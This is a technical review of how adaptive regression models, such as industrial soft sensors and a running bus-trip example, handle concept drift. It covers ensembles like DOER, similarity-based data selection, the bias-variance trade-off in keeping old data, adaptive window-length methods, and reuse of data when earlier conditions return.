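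Engineers in the process industries select data by similarity when they build *soft sensors*, models that use easily measured quantities to estimate one that is slow or expensive to measure. In *just-in-time learning*, a soft sensor stores past points. For each new input, it finds the most similar points, trains a small model on them, makes one prediction and discards the model. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Adaptive Machine Learning Agents with Limited Data* (2025), which is about monitoring cell cultures, measures similarity as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of inputs. *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring* (2025) compared several training strategies for the same kind of task. When historical data were scarce, just-in-time learning adapted slightly better than online updating, and both adapted better than ordinary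 batch training.

However, points with similar inputs can come from different concepts. Two dry trips at nine in the morning have identical inputs even if the bridge was open for one and closed for the other. Shao, Tian and Wang warn in *Supervised local and non-local structure preserving projections* that ignoring the output may put the wrong points into the training set. But just-in-time learning cannot compare stored outputs with the new one, because the new output is what it has to predict.

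*Just-in-time Modeling with a Combination of Input and Output Similarity Criterions* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares the stored outputs with one another instead. Its method first picks the points with the most similar inputs, then removes faulty measurements by dropping points whose outputs lie far from the rest. On data from an industrial erythromycin fermentation, with 1,274 stored samples and 182 to predict, the method was more accurate than two similarity measures that used only inputs.

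After a sudden change, though, the same rule can remove the points that matter. Suppose the method picks 20 trips and keeps 15, the same numbers as in one of the fermentation tests. Three of the 20 trips took place after the closure and lasted 36 minutes, and the other 17 lasted 30. Each new trip's duration differs from the others by a total of 102 minutes, and each old trip's by only 18. If the trips' inputs are about equally similar, the method removes the new trips first, because a few correct points from a new concept look like outliers.

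The power-plant system that Xu and colleagues built at General Electric avoids this problem by waiting for the newest output to arrive. It then finds stored points that match the newest point in both inputs and output, and trains a model on them to make the predictions that follow.

### DOER, the underlying ensemble

The system is a modified version of *DOER* (dynamic and on-line ensemble regression), which *Ensemble Learning Methodologies for Soft Sensor Development in Industrial Processes* (Soares, 2015) describes in full. DOER keeps up to $N$ models, each an OS-ELM, and combines their predictions in a weighted average. This avoids the main drawback of just-in-time learning, the need to train a model from scratch for every prediction.

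When a new output arrives, DOER calculates each model's mean squared error $E_j$ over the latest $m$ predictions, or over all its predictions if it has made fewer. With $\tilde{E}$ as the median of these errors across the ensemble, model $j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \exp\left(-\frac{E_j - \tilde{E}}{\tilde{E}}\right).$$

A model with the median error has a weight of 1, one with half the median error has a weight of 1.65, and one with four times the median error has a weight of 0.05. The weight depends only on errors on points that arrived after the model was created, so fitting the training data closely cannot raise it.

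DOER then updates every model with the new point and checks the ensemble's own prediction $\hat{y}$. If

$$\left|\frac{\hat{y} - y}{y}\right| > \alpha,$$

it trains another model on the latest $m$ points and gives it a starting weight of 1. If the ensemble is already full, the new model replaces the one with the highest recent error.

The threshold $\alpha$ has to suit the noise in the data. Soares used 4% for industrial data and 10% for artificial data. If the bus model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 minutes on a 30-minute trip, a 4% threshold would trigger a new model after 69% of trips even when nothing has changed. An engineer also can't simply apply the 4% to data in their original units, because Soares rescaled all outputs to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale a modest error is a large percentage of a small output. If bus trips last between 20 and 60 minutes, a 30-minute trip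 becomes 0.25, and an error of 1 minute becomes 10% instead of 3.3%.

Soares compared DOER with ten other methods on four artificial and six industrial datasets. The table gives the mean squared error for five of the datasets, averaged over five window sizes and multiplied by 1,000. AddExp is an earlier ensemble that also adds models over time.

| Dataset | One OS-ELM, updated at every point | New model at every point, latest window only | AddExp | DOER |
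| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, abrupt change in part of the input range | 9.11 | 14.41 | 6.81 | 6.89 |
| Artificial, abrupt and recurring changes | 16.75 | 24.20 | 11.75 | 11.72 |
| Polymerisation reactor | 10.70 | 0.79 | 2.73 | 0.66 |
| Cement kiln | 22.07 | 12.36 | 12.15 | 10.13 |
| Debutaniser column | 10.19 | 4.31 | 6.07 | 3.00 |

DOER had the lowest average error on every industrial dataset. It did no better than AddExp on the two artificial streams with abrupt changes, so its advantage seems to be in tracking processes that keep changing rather than in recovering from isolated jumps. Soares chose the thresholds after trying several values on the same datasets, but the choice made little difference on most of the industrial ones.

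The window size made more difference. On the debutaniser column, enlarging the window from 20 points to 60 doubled the error, from 1.98 to 3.95. On an artificial stream with a sequence of changes, a 20-point window was the best of those tested when the changes came fast and the worst when they came slowly. DOER needs more computation than most of the methods it was compared with, though it took less than half a second per point on the industrial data.

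DOER trains new models only on the latest window and updates every existing model with every new point, so models that fitted an earlier condition gradually lose that fit. Soares accepted this loss so that DOER could adapt quickly. An earlier ensemble in the same thesis leaves its models unchanged so that they can become useful again if an earlier condition returns.

### Adding a reservoir

Xu and colleagues add a second memory to DOER. The short-term memory still holds the latest $m$ points, and a reservoir holds a sample of $m$ older ones. The sampling is uniform, except that a point that triggers a new model always enters the reservoir. The reservoir therefore holds more outliers and more points from just after past changes than a uniform sample would.

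When the error exceeds the threshold, the system compares all $2m$ stored points with the newest one. The distance to stored point $j$ is

$$d_j = \sum_i (x_{\text{new},i} - x_{j,i})^2 + 5\sum_k (y_{\text{new},k} - y_{j,k})^2,$$

so a difference in an output counts five times as much as an equal difference in an input. For this to be meaningful, the variables must be on comparable scales. The system accepts the points whose distance is less than the mean distance minus one standard deviation, then tops up the training set to $m$ points.

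The output carries information about the hidden state that the inputs lack. If the output is $y = f(x, h)$ plus noise, and two points have nearly the same inputs $x$ but very different outputs, the difference comes from the hidden variable $h$ or the noise. When the noise is small, similar outputs at similar inputs therefore mean similar hidden states. For example, a gas turbine that produces more power than before at the same air temperature, humidity and vane angle probably has a cleaner compressor, even though no sensor measures the compressor's efficiency.

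The acceptance threshold always admits fewer than $m$ of the $2m$ candidates, because in any set of numbers, fewer than half can lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. If the distances were normally distributed, it would admit only about 16% of them. The top-up always has to supply the rest. If it takes the next closest points, the threshold has no effect, and the rule amounts to training on the closer half of the memory, however little that half resembles the newest point.

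### An example with six trips

Suppose each memory holds three trips and rainfall is the only input. The bridge has just closed, and the first trip around it takes 36 minutes in 2 mm of rain. Dividing rainfall differences by 2 mm and time differences by 3 minutes puts the variables on comparable scales. The short-term memory includes the newest trip, which is at distance zero from itself.

| Trip | Memory | Bridge | Distance, inputs only | Distance, inputs and output |
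| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest: 36 minutes in 2 mm | Short-term | Closed | 0 | 0 |
| A: 30 minutes in 2 mm | Short-term | Open | 0 | 20.0 |
| B: 31 minutes in 3 mm | Short-term | Open | 0.25 | 14.1 |
| C: 35 minutes in dry weather | Reservoir | Closed last year | 1 | 1.6 |
| D: 31 minutes in 5 mm | Reservoir | Open | 2.25 | 16.1 |
| E: 36 minutes in 12 mm | Reservoir | Open | 25 | 25.0 |

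The three closest trips by inputs alone are the newest one, A and B. Their mean is 32.3 minutes. These are also the three trips in the short-term memory, so plain DOER would train on the same set.

With the output included, the mean distance is 12.8 and the standard deviation is 9.2, so the threshold is 3.6. Only the newest trip and C are below it. The next closest trip, B, fills the remaining place, although it is stale because it predates the closure. The training set now has a mean of 34 minutes, which is closer to the truth. Trip E also took 36 minutes, but that was due to a downpour, and it is excluded because its rainfall differs.

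The fivefold weight on outputs matters for trips in different weather. A 38-minute trip in 6 mm of rain during last year's closure has a distance of 6.2, well below trip A's 20. If inputs and outputs counted equally, the distances would be 4.4 and 4.0, and the stale trip A would rank higher. But the weight can also let a similar output outweigh a real difference in inputs. A 34-minute trip over the open bridge in 8 mm of rain has a distance of 11.2 and would displace B, although it was slow only because of the rain.

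The SAM-kNN regressor of Jakob and colleagues handles the same conflict by deleting the old point. It could permanently remove trips A and B from its long-term memory, whereas the power-plant system only leaves such points out of one training set. They stay in memory until newer points overwrite them, so a mistaken exclusion can be corrected at the next alarm. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (2026) argues that cleaning in the original SAM-kNN classifier may permanently discard information when the evidence of change is uncertain.

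### The first alarm after a change

A large jump can push the error over the threshold and trigger the alarm at the first point from the new concept. Only that one new point is then available for training, so with $m = 20$, the other 19 points in the training set are old.

In plain DOER, those 19 come from just before the change, so the first new model is nearly the same as the old ones. As alarms continue, each new model has one more new trip in its training data than the last. If the models predict the mean trip time and there is no noise, the model trained after $k$ new trips predicts $30 + 0.3k$ minutes. The prediction first comes within 4% of 36 minutes at the 16th trip.

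The reservoir can speed this up only if it contains old points that resemble the new state. If it held 19 suitable trips from last year's closure, even the first new model would be nearly right. The system would then be using a single new point to identify an old concept, rather than learning a new one from new data.

A single accurate new model cannot correct the ensemble's prediction, because DOER never gives a model a weight above 2.72 and sets weights relative to the median error. After a change most models are old, so the median error is that of an old model. Suppose there are 15 models and every new one is perfect from the start, while the old ones barely adapt. With seven new models, the combined prediction is still almost 2 minutes too low. The old models lose their influence only when eight of the 15 are new, because the median then drops to the error of a new model. Better training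 data cannot make the ensemble recover much faster than that. In one example from Xu and colleagues, their version recovered 13 data points after a sudden change.

### When the memory holds nothing similar

*Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) identifies the major limitation of just-in-time learning as its dependence on matching historical data. The power-plant system also depends on such data at the first alarm. Because it always fills its training set, it cannot report when memory contains no matching data.

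In the simulated turbine series with sudden changes, the compressor's efficiency starts at 1.0 and later jumps twice from 0.9 to 1.1. The 1.1 level is new at the first jump but already in the series' history at the second. Xu and colleagues pool the results for the two jumps, although a memory of old data should help much more at the second.

We can estimate how much the reservoir helps. Suppose it is a uniform sample, the weather is constant and power rises in proportion to efficiency. Just after the first jump, the short-term memory is almost entirely at an efficiency of 0.9, while the reservoir is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.0. The closer half of the candidates is then essentially the whole reservoir, with an average efficiency of 0.95. A model trained on that half closes about a quarter of the gap between 0.9 and 1.1, while a model trained on the latest window closes almost none of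 it. Once half of the short-term memory is new, training on the closer half closes 69% of the gap and training on the latest window closes 50%. The reservoir helps even though none of its points match the new state, because its points from when the compressor was cleanest are closer to that state than the points at 0.9.

If both declines lasted equally long, the reservoir's average efficiency at the second jump is 0.975, and the first new model closes 38% of the gap. The improvement is small, even though the turbine has been in this state before, because only an eighth of the reservoir has an efficiency above 1.05 and the rule has to fill all $m$ places. A smaller training set would match the new state better, but with $m = 40$ it would have about five points, far too few to fit a neural network with nine inputs. The real system should have somewhat more matching points than this estimate,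 because points that trigger a new model always enter the reservoir.

### When the newest point is misleading

The rule compares every stored point with a single measurement, so an error in that measurement affects the whole training set. Suppose each memory holds 50 trips, the bridge is open, and a bus with a flat tyre takes 61 minutes. The stored trips closest to 61 minutes are the slowest ones. If trip times vary by 3 minutes around a mean of 30, the slower half averages 32.4 minutes, and adding the faulty trip brings the new model's prediction to 33. Plain DOER, training on the latest 50 trips, would predict 30.6, so selecting by output makes the outlier's effect five times as large.

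The new model is one of 15 with equal weight, so it shifts the next prediction by only about 0.2 minutes, and its weight then falls as its errors accumulate. The faulty trip also has longer-lasting effects, since it enters the reservoir and, if the ensemble is full, the new model replaces an existing one. Waiting for a second large error before selecting similar points would prevent most of these effects but delay the selection by one point.

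When the data contain ordinary noise, a rule that favours points with a similar output also flattens the fitted relation between inputs and output, because it narrows the range of outputs in the training data. Suppose one input and the noise contribute equally to the spread of the output, and the true slope is 1. If selection by output alone halves that spread, the fitted slope falls to 0.4. A bus model trained this way would underestimate the effect of rain. Without noise or hidden variation, the slope would stay at 1, so the method suits precise plant measurements much better than bus trips.

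### How much the memory adds

Xu and colleagues compared their version with plain DOER around the changes in the simulated series and around compressor washes in records from a real plant. *Heat rate* is the fuel energy a plant uses to generate a unit of electricity. The table shows the MAPE in percent.

| Data | DOER | DOER with reservoir and selection | Relative difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
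| Simulated, sudden changes | 2.219 | 2.116 | 5% lower |
| Simulated, gradual changes | 1.370 | 1.546 | 13% higher |
| Real washes, power | 1.278 | 1.114 | 13% lower |
| Real washes, heat rate | 0.774 | 0.615 | 21% lower |

On the simulated sudden changes, a single OS-ELM had an error of 5.15%, and most of the improvement on it came from the ensemble. DOER lowered the error by 2.9 percentage points, and the reservoir and selection rule lowered it by another 0.1. The scores understate how much the memory helps recovery, because they include 100 points from before each change, when the memory is of little use. Still, the gain is small enough that its consistency matters. With 265 series, an average difference of 0.1 points is at least two standard errors from zero only if the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation across series below about 0.84 points.

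The reservoir worsened predictions on gradual changes by more percentage points than it improved them on sudden ones. This is probably because a steadily declining compressor is always in a state it has not been in before. The latest window is therefore the best available training set, and any reservoir point that replaces a recent one dates from when the compressor was cleaner. Noise in the newest output can make an old point look like a good match.

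The method should work best after a wash, which returns the compressor to roughly the state it was in after earlier washes. The larger gains on the real records fit this explanation. They are also the most relevant results for a plant operator, although the error for power remained above the 1% that operators expect. The comparison does not separate the effect of the reservoir from that of the selection rule. Testing a version that drew its training points at random from both memories, or that measured distance on the inputs alone, would have shown whether the gains come from matching the output.

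### A simpler method on similar data

A comparison with the alternating learners described earlier, which pair a long-memory model with one trained on the latest 20 points, gives a rough check on whether this method is worthwhile. Both tests appear to use the same simulated series, since the simulator and the number of series of each type match. Over whole series, the modified DOER had a MAPE of 0.813% on the sudden changes and 0.474% on the gradual ones, an average of 0.654% when weighted by the number of series. Xu and colleagues report 0.562% for alternating learners over both types together, about 14% lower.

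Nobody ran the two methods side by side, and the noise in the series or the initial training may have differed. Alternating learners also predicted only power. Whole-series averages consist mostly of points far from any jump, so the simpler method may have gained its advantage there rather than during recovery. The simpler method's published examples, one series of each type, had errors of 0.682% for sudden and 0.364% for gradual change, but two series are too few to show where the advantage came from.

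Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect the more elaborate system to be more accurate on these series. Alternating learners would be the sensible method to try first, because they need less storage and replace an outdated model outright instead of waiting for new models to outnumber old ones. The reservoir is worth its extra storage and computation if the plant's records show that washes repeatedly return the compressor to earlier states and that matching old points to the newest output shortens recovery.

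## When does old data mislead a model after a sudden change?

Old data pull a new model's predictions towards a relationship that no longer holds, but they also help to average out noise. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the change, the amount of noise and the number of new points.

Suppose a share $r$ of the training data is old, and the old and new inputs have the same distribution. Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ be the correct coefficients of a linear model before and after the change. With enough data, least squares arrives at

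$$\hat\theta = (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{new}} + r\,\theta_{\text{old}} = \theta_{\text{new}} + r\,(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_{\text{new}}),$$

which is a fraction $r$ of the way back to the old relation. If the model predicts only a mean, the mean has shifted by $\Delta$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the expected squared error of an estimate from $N$ points is

$$r^2\Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

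The first term is the squared bias, which depends on the share of old data in the training set but not on the set's size. The second is the variance, which falls as the training set grows, whatever the age of the points.

Suppose trip times on a longer bus route have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the agency has 90 trips from before a change and 10 from after it. If the change added 10 minutes, training on all 100 trips gives an expected squared error of $0.9^2 \times 10^2 + 25/100$, or about 81, while training on only the 10 new trips gives $25/10 = 2.5$. If the change added only half a minute, the error is 0.45 with the old trips and still 2.5 without them.

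With $n$ new and $o$ old points, the two choices are equally good when the shift is

$$\Delta^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{o}},$$

which is 1.67 minutes here. The right-hand side is also the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. Old data therefore start to do harm while the change is still very hard to detect. At the break-even shift, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change only 17% of the time.

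The agency could also compromise, either by keeping a few old trips or by giving the old average a reduced weight. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the best weight for the old average as

$$\beta^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\Delta^2 + \sigma^2/o + \sigma^2/n}.$$

The expected squared errors, in squared minutes, are then:

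| Training data | Shift of 0.5 minutes | Shift of 1.67 minutes | Shift of 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 trips | 0.45 | 2.5 | 81.3 |
| Latest 20 trips, half of them old | 1.31 | 1.94 | 26.3 |
| Only the 10 new trips | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All trips, old average at its best weight | 0.44 | 1.38 | 2.44 |

Giving the old trips the best weight nearly halves the error at the break-even shift. After a large change, that weight is only 2%, and deleting the old trips works almost as well. But calculating the weight requires $\Delta$, which the agency has to estimate from the same ten trips.

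Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that using data from before a break can be optimal when forecasting with a regression model that has several inputs. Old data are worth more to such models because the variance from estimating the coefficients grows roughly in proportion to their number. With four coefficients instead of one, the typical change in the predictions would have to be about twice as large, 3.3 minutes, before the old trips did more harm than good. If all ten new trips took place in dry weather, the model can learn the effect of rain only from the old trips.

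### How stale data stay in the training set

Under recursive least squares without forgetting, the share of old data falls as slowly as in a uniform reservoir. If $T$ points came before the change, the squared bias, added up over all later predictions, comes to about

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{T}{T+n}\right)^2\Delta^2 \approx T\Delta^2.$$

If a bridge closes after 1,000 ordinary trips, the model's errors from the closure therefore add up to the same total as 1,000 trips with the full 6-minute error. With ten times as much history, the total is ten times as large.

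A sliding window of $W$ points limits this total to about $W\Delta^2/3$ but leaves more noise afterwards. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) shows both effects in anomaly detection, the search for unusual data points. The experiment compared windows of 100 to 2,000 points for a single model with no drift detector. After the drift, the model with the 2,000-point window adapted more slowly than the one with the 100-point window but eventually performed best. The model with the 1,000-point window came second and adapted considerably sooner than the one with the 2,000-point window.

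Replay, which mixes stored examples into training, can cause a more lasting error. Suppose the new data and the memory have equal weight in training, and a share $s$ of the memory is stale. A model fitted by least squares then settles a fraction $s/2$ of the way from the new concept back to the old one. If the whole memory predates the bridge closure, the bus model settles at 33 minutes instead of 36. More new trips correct this only if they also replace the old ones in memory, whereas recursive least squares eventually recovers.

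### The cost of deleting good data

The opposite mistake is to delete old data after a false alarm. If nothing has changed on the longer route, all 100 trips are valid and the expected squared error is 0.25. Deleting 90 of them raises it tenfold. The loss shrinks as new trips arrive, and adds up to about

$$\sigma^2\ln\frac{n+o}{n},$$

or 58 squared minutes. Failing to delete the old trips after a 10-minute change costs about 8,100 in total, as much as 140 false alarms. This favours a sensitive detector, but only because a mean is so easy to relearn. A neural network may need thousands of points to recover what it learned from the deleted data.

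Yang and colleagues measured both mistakes with simulated robots. The robots learn a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the result of each action, and use it to learn how to move. Predicting the robot's next state is largely regression. The main tests trained a walking robot with DreamerV3, a widely used method of this kind. The researchers changed the strength of the robot's motors during training and compared a memory of the full history with one of only the latest 10,000 steps. The score is the average reward per episode over the 90,000 simulation frames after the change, so higher is better. Each figure is an average of five runs.

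| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Motors alternating between full and half strength | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Deleting old data helped after large permanent changes, but lowered the score by 21% when nothing had changed. It also did harm when the motors regained their strength every so often, because the deleted data would have become useful again.

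The size of the change mattered, as predicted. With motors permanently at 60% strength, the short memory lowered the score by 154 points compared with the full history. At 50%, it raised the score by 68 points in runs from the same set of starting models. For this robot, the short memory therefore starts to help at some strength between 50% and 60%.

A second comparison, with separately trained starting models, tested two other memories. One was a reservoir of 10,000 steps. The other lost all its contents once, at the first change, and then kept everything that followed.

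| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 steps | Reservoir of 10,000 steps | One-time reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motors permanently at half strength | 220 | 288 | 128 | 425 |
| Motors alternating | 487 | 287 | 249 | 312 |

The reservoir had the lowest score in both rows. Its share of stale data was about the same as the full history's, but it was smaller and so had more variance. The one-time reset did best after the permanent change, probably because its memory could grow beyond 10,000 steps while containing only current data. However, it had the advantage of being reset at exactly the right moment, and its score varied a lot between runs (the standard error was 66).

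These scores measure how well the robot walks, which depends on more than the accuracy of its predictions. The benefit of forgetting also depended on the learning method. With TD-MPC2, another method that uses a world model, the short memory raised the score by only 8 points (standard error 15) after motor damage, but still lowered it by 123 when conditions alternated.

Yang and colleagues also tried to choose the memory automatically, using estimates of how large the change was and how well a data point's age indicated whether the point was stale. Their detector found the drop to half strength one episode after it happened in all five runs, but the selection rule chose the better memory in only three. Across 24 recorded runs, the rule chose correctly in 19. It analysed complete recordings, so a robot could not yet use it while running.

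### Deleting only the outdated points

A system can avoid some of this loss by deleting only the outdated part of its memory. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) do this in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* for image classifiers that learn new classes over time and rehearse old ones from a reservoir.

When a known class reappears, *Adaptive Memory Realignment* (AMR) feeds the class's stored and new images to a fixed, previously trained network and measures how uncertain the network's predictions are. If the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two sets of uncertainties exceeds a threshold, AMR replaces each stored image of that class with a new labelled one and leaves the other classes unchanged.

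In the main experiments, the images of known classes changed partway through training. The table shows final accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after one such change. The classifier used the simplest form of replay. *Full relearning* means retraining on a complete new set of labelled images for the changed classes.

| Images in memory | No drift | Drift, no response | Drift, AMR | Drift, full relearning |
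| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
| 5,000 | 66.2 | 47.6 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

With 5,000 stored images, AMR came within 1.4 percentage points of full relearning and needed far fewer new labels. It also did better than the same classifier did without any drift, and removing stale images cannot explain that. The new images probably also retrained the network on classes it had been forgetting. Testing a version that added the new images without deleting the old ones would have shown how much the deletion contributed.

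Ashrafee and colleagues observe that drift reduces accuracy more when the memory is larger. Accuracy fell by 19 points with the large memory and by only 2 with the small one. But the classifier with the small memory was already inaccurate before the drift, and it remained the less accurate of the two afterward. With ER-ACE, a stronger replay method, the losses were much closer, at 24 and 20 points.

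Deleting old data can also lower accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a memory of 500 images holds two or three per class. With the replay method SER, accuracy after two changes was 10.7% with no response to the changes and 7.3% with AMR.

AMR would be harder to use for regression because regression data has no class labels to show which points belong together. After the bridge closes, the agency would want to delete trips over the bridge and keep the rest, but it could do this only if it had recorded each trip's route. SAM-kNN instead deletes individual points that conflict with recent points nearby.

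Ashrafee and colleagues justify AMR with a theorem about how slowly an ordinary reservoir discards outdated images. In the proof, they assume that each new image overwrites any given stored image with probability $1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the memory. This holds for a reservoir that accepts every arrival, such as Aggarwal's biased version. Under the classical rule, the probability at arrival number $t$ is only $1/t$.

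Suppose a memory of 5,000 images has already processed 20,000, and another 1,000 arrive. The proof's formula gives each old image an 18% chance of being overwritten. Under the classical rule, the chance is 4.8%, and it falls for later batches of the same size. Because of this mistake, the proof underestimates how long old images stay in memory, and the case for deliberate deletion is stronger than the proof suggests.

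According to the theorem, the chance of replacing *all* outdated images of a class also approaches zero as the number of classes grows. But if the memory size and the number of new images stay fixed, the proof's reasoning implies that the chance rises, because each class has fewer stored images to replace. Either way, the chance is negligible for a class with hundreds of stored images.

### Choosing how far back to look

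The break-even formula requires the size and date of the change, which are unknown in deployment. Several recent methods choose the length of the training window without this information, and their results are provably close to the best possible.

In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) start with a window containing only the latest point and repeatedly test whether to double it. At each step, the algorithm calculates each candidate model's average loss on the latest $r$ points and on the latest $2r$, then takes the largest difference between the two averages for any model. If this difference is at most $4S(r)$, where $S(r)$ is a bound on the random error with $r$ points, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and trains on the latest $r$ points.

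The algorithm never estimates the drift itself, which would be impossible with a single point from the current distribution. It only checks whether doubling the window would bring in more drift than the reduction in noise can justify. With high probability, the resulting error is at most a constant multiple of

$$\min_{r}\left[\frac{C}{\sqrt{r}} + D_r\right],$$

apart from a term that grows extremely slowly with $r$. Here $C$ reflects the complexity of the model, and $D_r$ is the largest difference between the current distribution and any of the last $r$. The guarantee is therefore nearly as good as if someone had known the drift and picked the best window in advance.

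The proof assumes that the points are independent, that $S(r)$ is known, and that a computer can find the largest difference in loss. Finding this difference is a standard optimisation problem for linear regression with bounded inputs, outputs and coefficients, but it is too hard to solve exactly for many other models. Consecutive bus trips stuck in the same traffic jam would violate the independence assumption.

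Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare fitted models instead of distributions. Their method, SAWS (stability-based adaptive window selection), fits a model $\hat\theta_k$ to each candidate window of length $k$. It then tests that model on the data in every shorter window $i$, and rejects the longer window if

$$f_i(\hat\theta_k) - f_i(\hat\theta_i) > \tau(i),$$

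where $f_i$ is the average loss over the latest $i$ points and $\tau(i)$ is a threshold that shrinks as $i$ grows. The method uses the longest window that passes every test. In other words, it prefers more data unless the resulting model is clearly worse on recent points. A change in the inputs that does not affect the best model has little effect on the choice.

An efficient version tries only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on points, plus the previous window extended by one point. It saves memory by discarding data older than the window it selects. However, after a false alarm the window can grow by only one point per step, and the discarded data are unavailable if the earlier concept returns.

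The bus route with the bridge shows how the two procedures differ. Suppose 1,000 trips of 30 minutes precede the closure, trips then take 36 minutes, and both methods tolerate a difference of four standard errors of the shorter window's mean. For trip times that vary by 3 minutes, this is $12/\sqrt{r}$ minutes with $r$ trips. Leaving out the random noise itself, a simplified version of each method that predicts only a mean gives these predictions:

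| Trips since the closure | Doubling the window | Efficient SAWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 30.1 | 33.0 |
| 16 | 30.2 | 34.0 |
| 23 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| 32 | 36.0 | 34.8 |
| 42 | 33.9 | 35.0 |

SAWS reacts sooner because it compares long windows directly with very short ones. The doubling method compares each window only with the next larger one, so the difference stays small until many new trips have arrived. Its predictions also get worse again at the 42nd trip, when the window grows from 32 trips to 64 and includes 22 old ones. By then, SAWS has already discarded all but eight old trips. A guarantee that holds up to a constant factor allows errors like these, and the constants in the doubling method's proof would require a tolerance even larger than four standard errors.

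Huang and Wang prove a bound on the total error over the whole stream, beyond that of a model that always knew the best current coefficients. For problems such as linear regression with $d$ coefficients and one new point at a time, this excess is at most about

$$J\,(d+1),$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. $J$ is the number of stretches during which the best coefficients barely change. Each sudden change therefore costs roughly as much as learning $d$ coefficients afresh. They also prove that no method can do substantially better on every stream with the same number of stretches. The bound assumes independent data, a limited range of coefficients and inputs that vary enough to identify each coefficient.

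Huang and Wang found that SAWS consistently had a lower total excess error than four fixed-window rules in simulated linear regression with ten coefficients and repeated sudden changes. They also used temperature, rainfall and sunshine to predict daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, from 2016 to 2020. SAWS was about as accurate as a 30-day window, the best of seven fixed windows, which an engineer would not have known to choose in advance.

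SAWS still needs a suitable threshold. The theory specifies how $\tau(i)$ should shrink but leaves open a constant that depends on the noise and the type of model. Huang and Wang set this constant to 0.3 for the simulated regression and 10 for the electricity data, and they leave automatic threshold selection to future work.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) estimates the threshold from the data. For each shorter window, the method repeatedly draws a random sample of the same size from the window's points, with replacement, and refits the model. It records how much worse each refitted model does on the original window than the model fitted to that window. The threshold is a high percentile of these differences, such as the 90th. It adjusts to the noise and to the units of the output. A variant that draws blocks of consecutive points allows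 for dependent data.

For a mean, the 90th percentile corresponds to a tolerance of about 1.6 standard errors, stricter than the four in the bus example. The method should therefore react to smaller changes, but it should also shorten the window unnecessarily more often. Li and colleagues prove that, when estimating a mean, the probability of rejecting an overlong window that crosses a large enough break approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. In their tests on financial risk, the method often did better than SAWS, but not always.

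*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) makes a similar improvement for estimating how often each category occurs. Its algorithm estimates the random error from the data instead of relying on a worst-case bound.

The best training window also depends on the model. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* that a complex model needs a long window to control its variance, which exposes it to more outdated data. They compared models that predict the returns of 17 US industry portfolios. In each of the three recessions between 1990 and 2016, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest trained on the full history in more than half of the industries.

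Their method therefore chooses the type of model and the window together, by comparing candidates in pairs on recent data. Its average $R^2$ over the whole period was 0.049, 14% higher than the best alternative with a fixed window. In the 1990 recession its $R^2$ was 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long ones. These values are tiny because stock returns are very hard to predict. By the same reasoning, the transit agency might do best to switch to a simple average of recent trips just after the bridge closes, and return to its more detailed model once it has data from enough new trips.

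## How can a learner reuse old data when earlier conditions return?

Deleting outdated trips helps while the bridge is closed, but when it reopens, those trips would have been the agency's best training data. When drift is recurring, whether a stored point is stale depends on which concept is active now, and its age is a poor guide. R-TBS handles recurrence by always keeping some old data, but this means it always trains on some wrong data. A learner that could identify which concept each point came from could avoid this problem.

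Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, calculate how much a learner can gain by reusing old data. In their setting, the mean of a stream of $T$ noisy points switches $S$ times among $M$ recurring values. A learner that knows when the changes happen but starts afresh after each one makes a total error that grows as $\sigma\sqrt{ST}$. If it also knows which earlier stretches match the current one and pools their data, the error grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{MT}$.

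Suppose the bridge opens or closes every 100 trips over 10,000 trips, and trip times vary by 3 minutes. If the agency starts afresh after each change, its estimates of the typical trip time are off by about 4,400 minutes in total. If it pools data from all the periods when the bridge was in the same state, the total is about 670. Real learners have to detect the changes themselves, and they make some errors before they notice each one. Gafni and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve the full gain if the number of changes grows much faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

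### What to store

A system can keep the old points, models trained on them, or summaries of them. Points are the most flexible, since an engineer can re-sort them later and train any kind of model, but they take up space and may raise privacy problems. A stored model can predict as soon as its concept returns. For this reason, *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) keeps a separate time-series forecaster for each concept. But if a model has learned from a mixture of two concepts, nobody can separate them afterwards.

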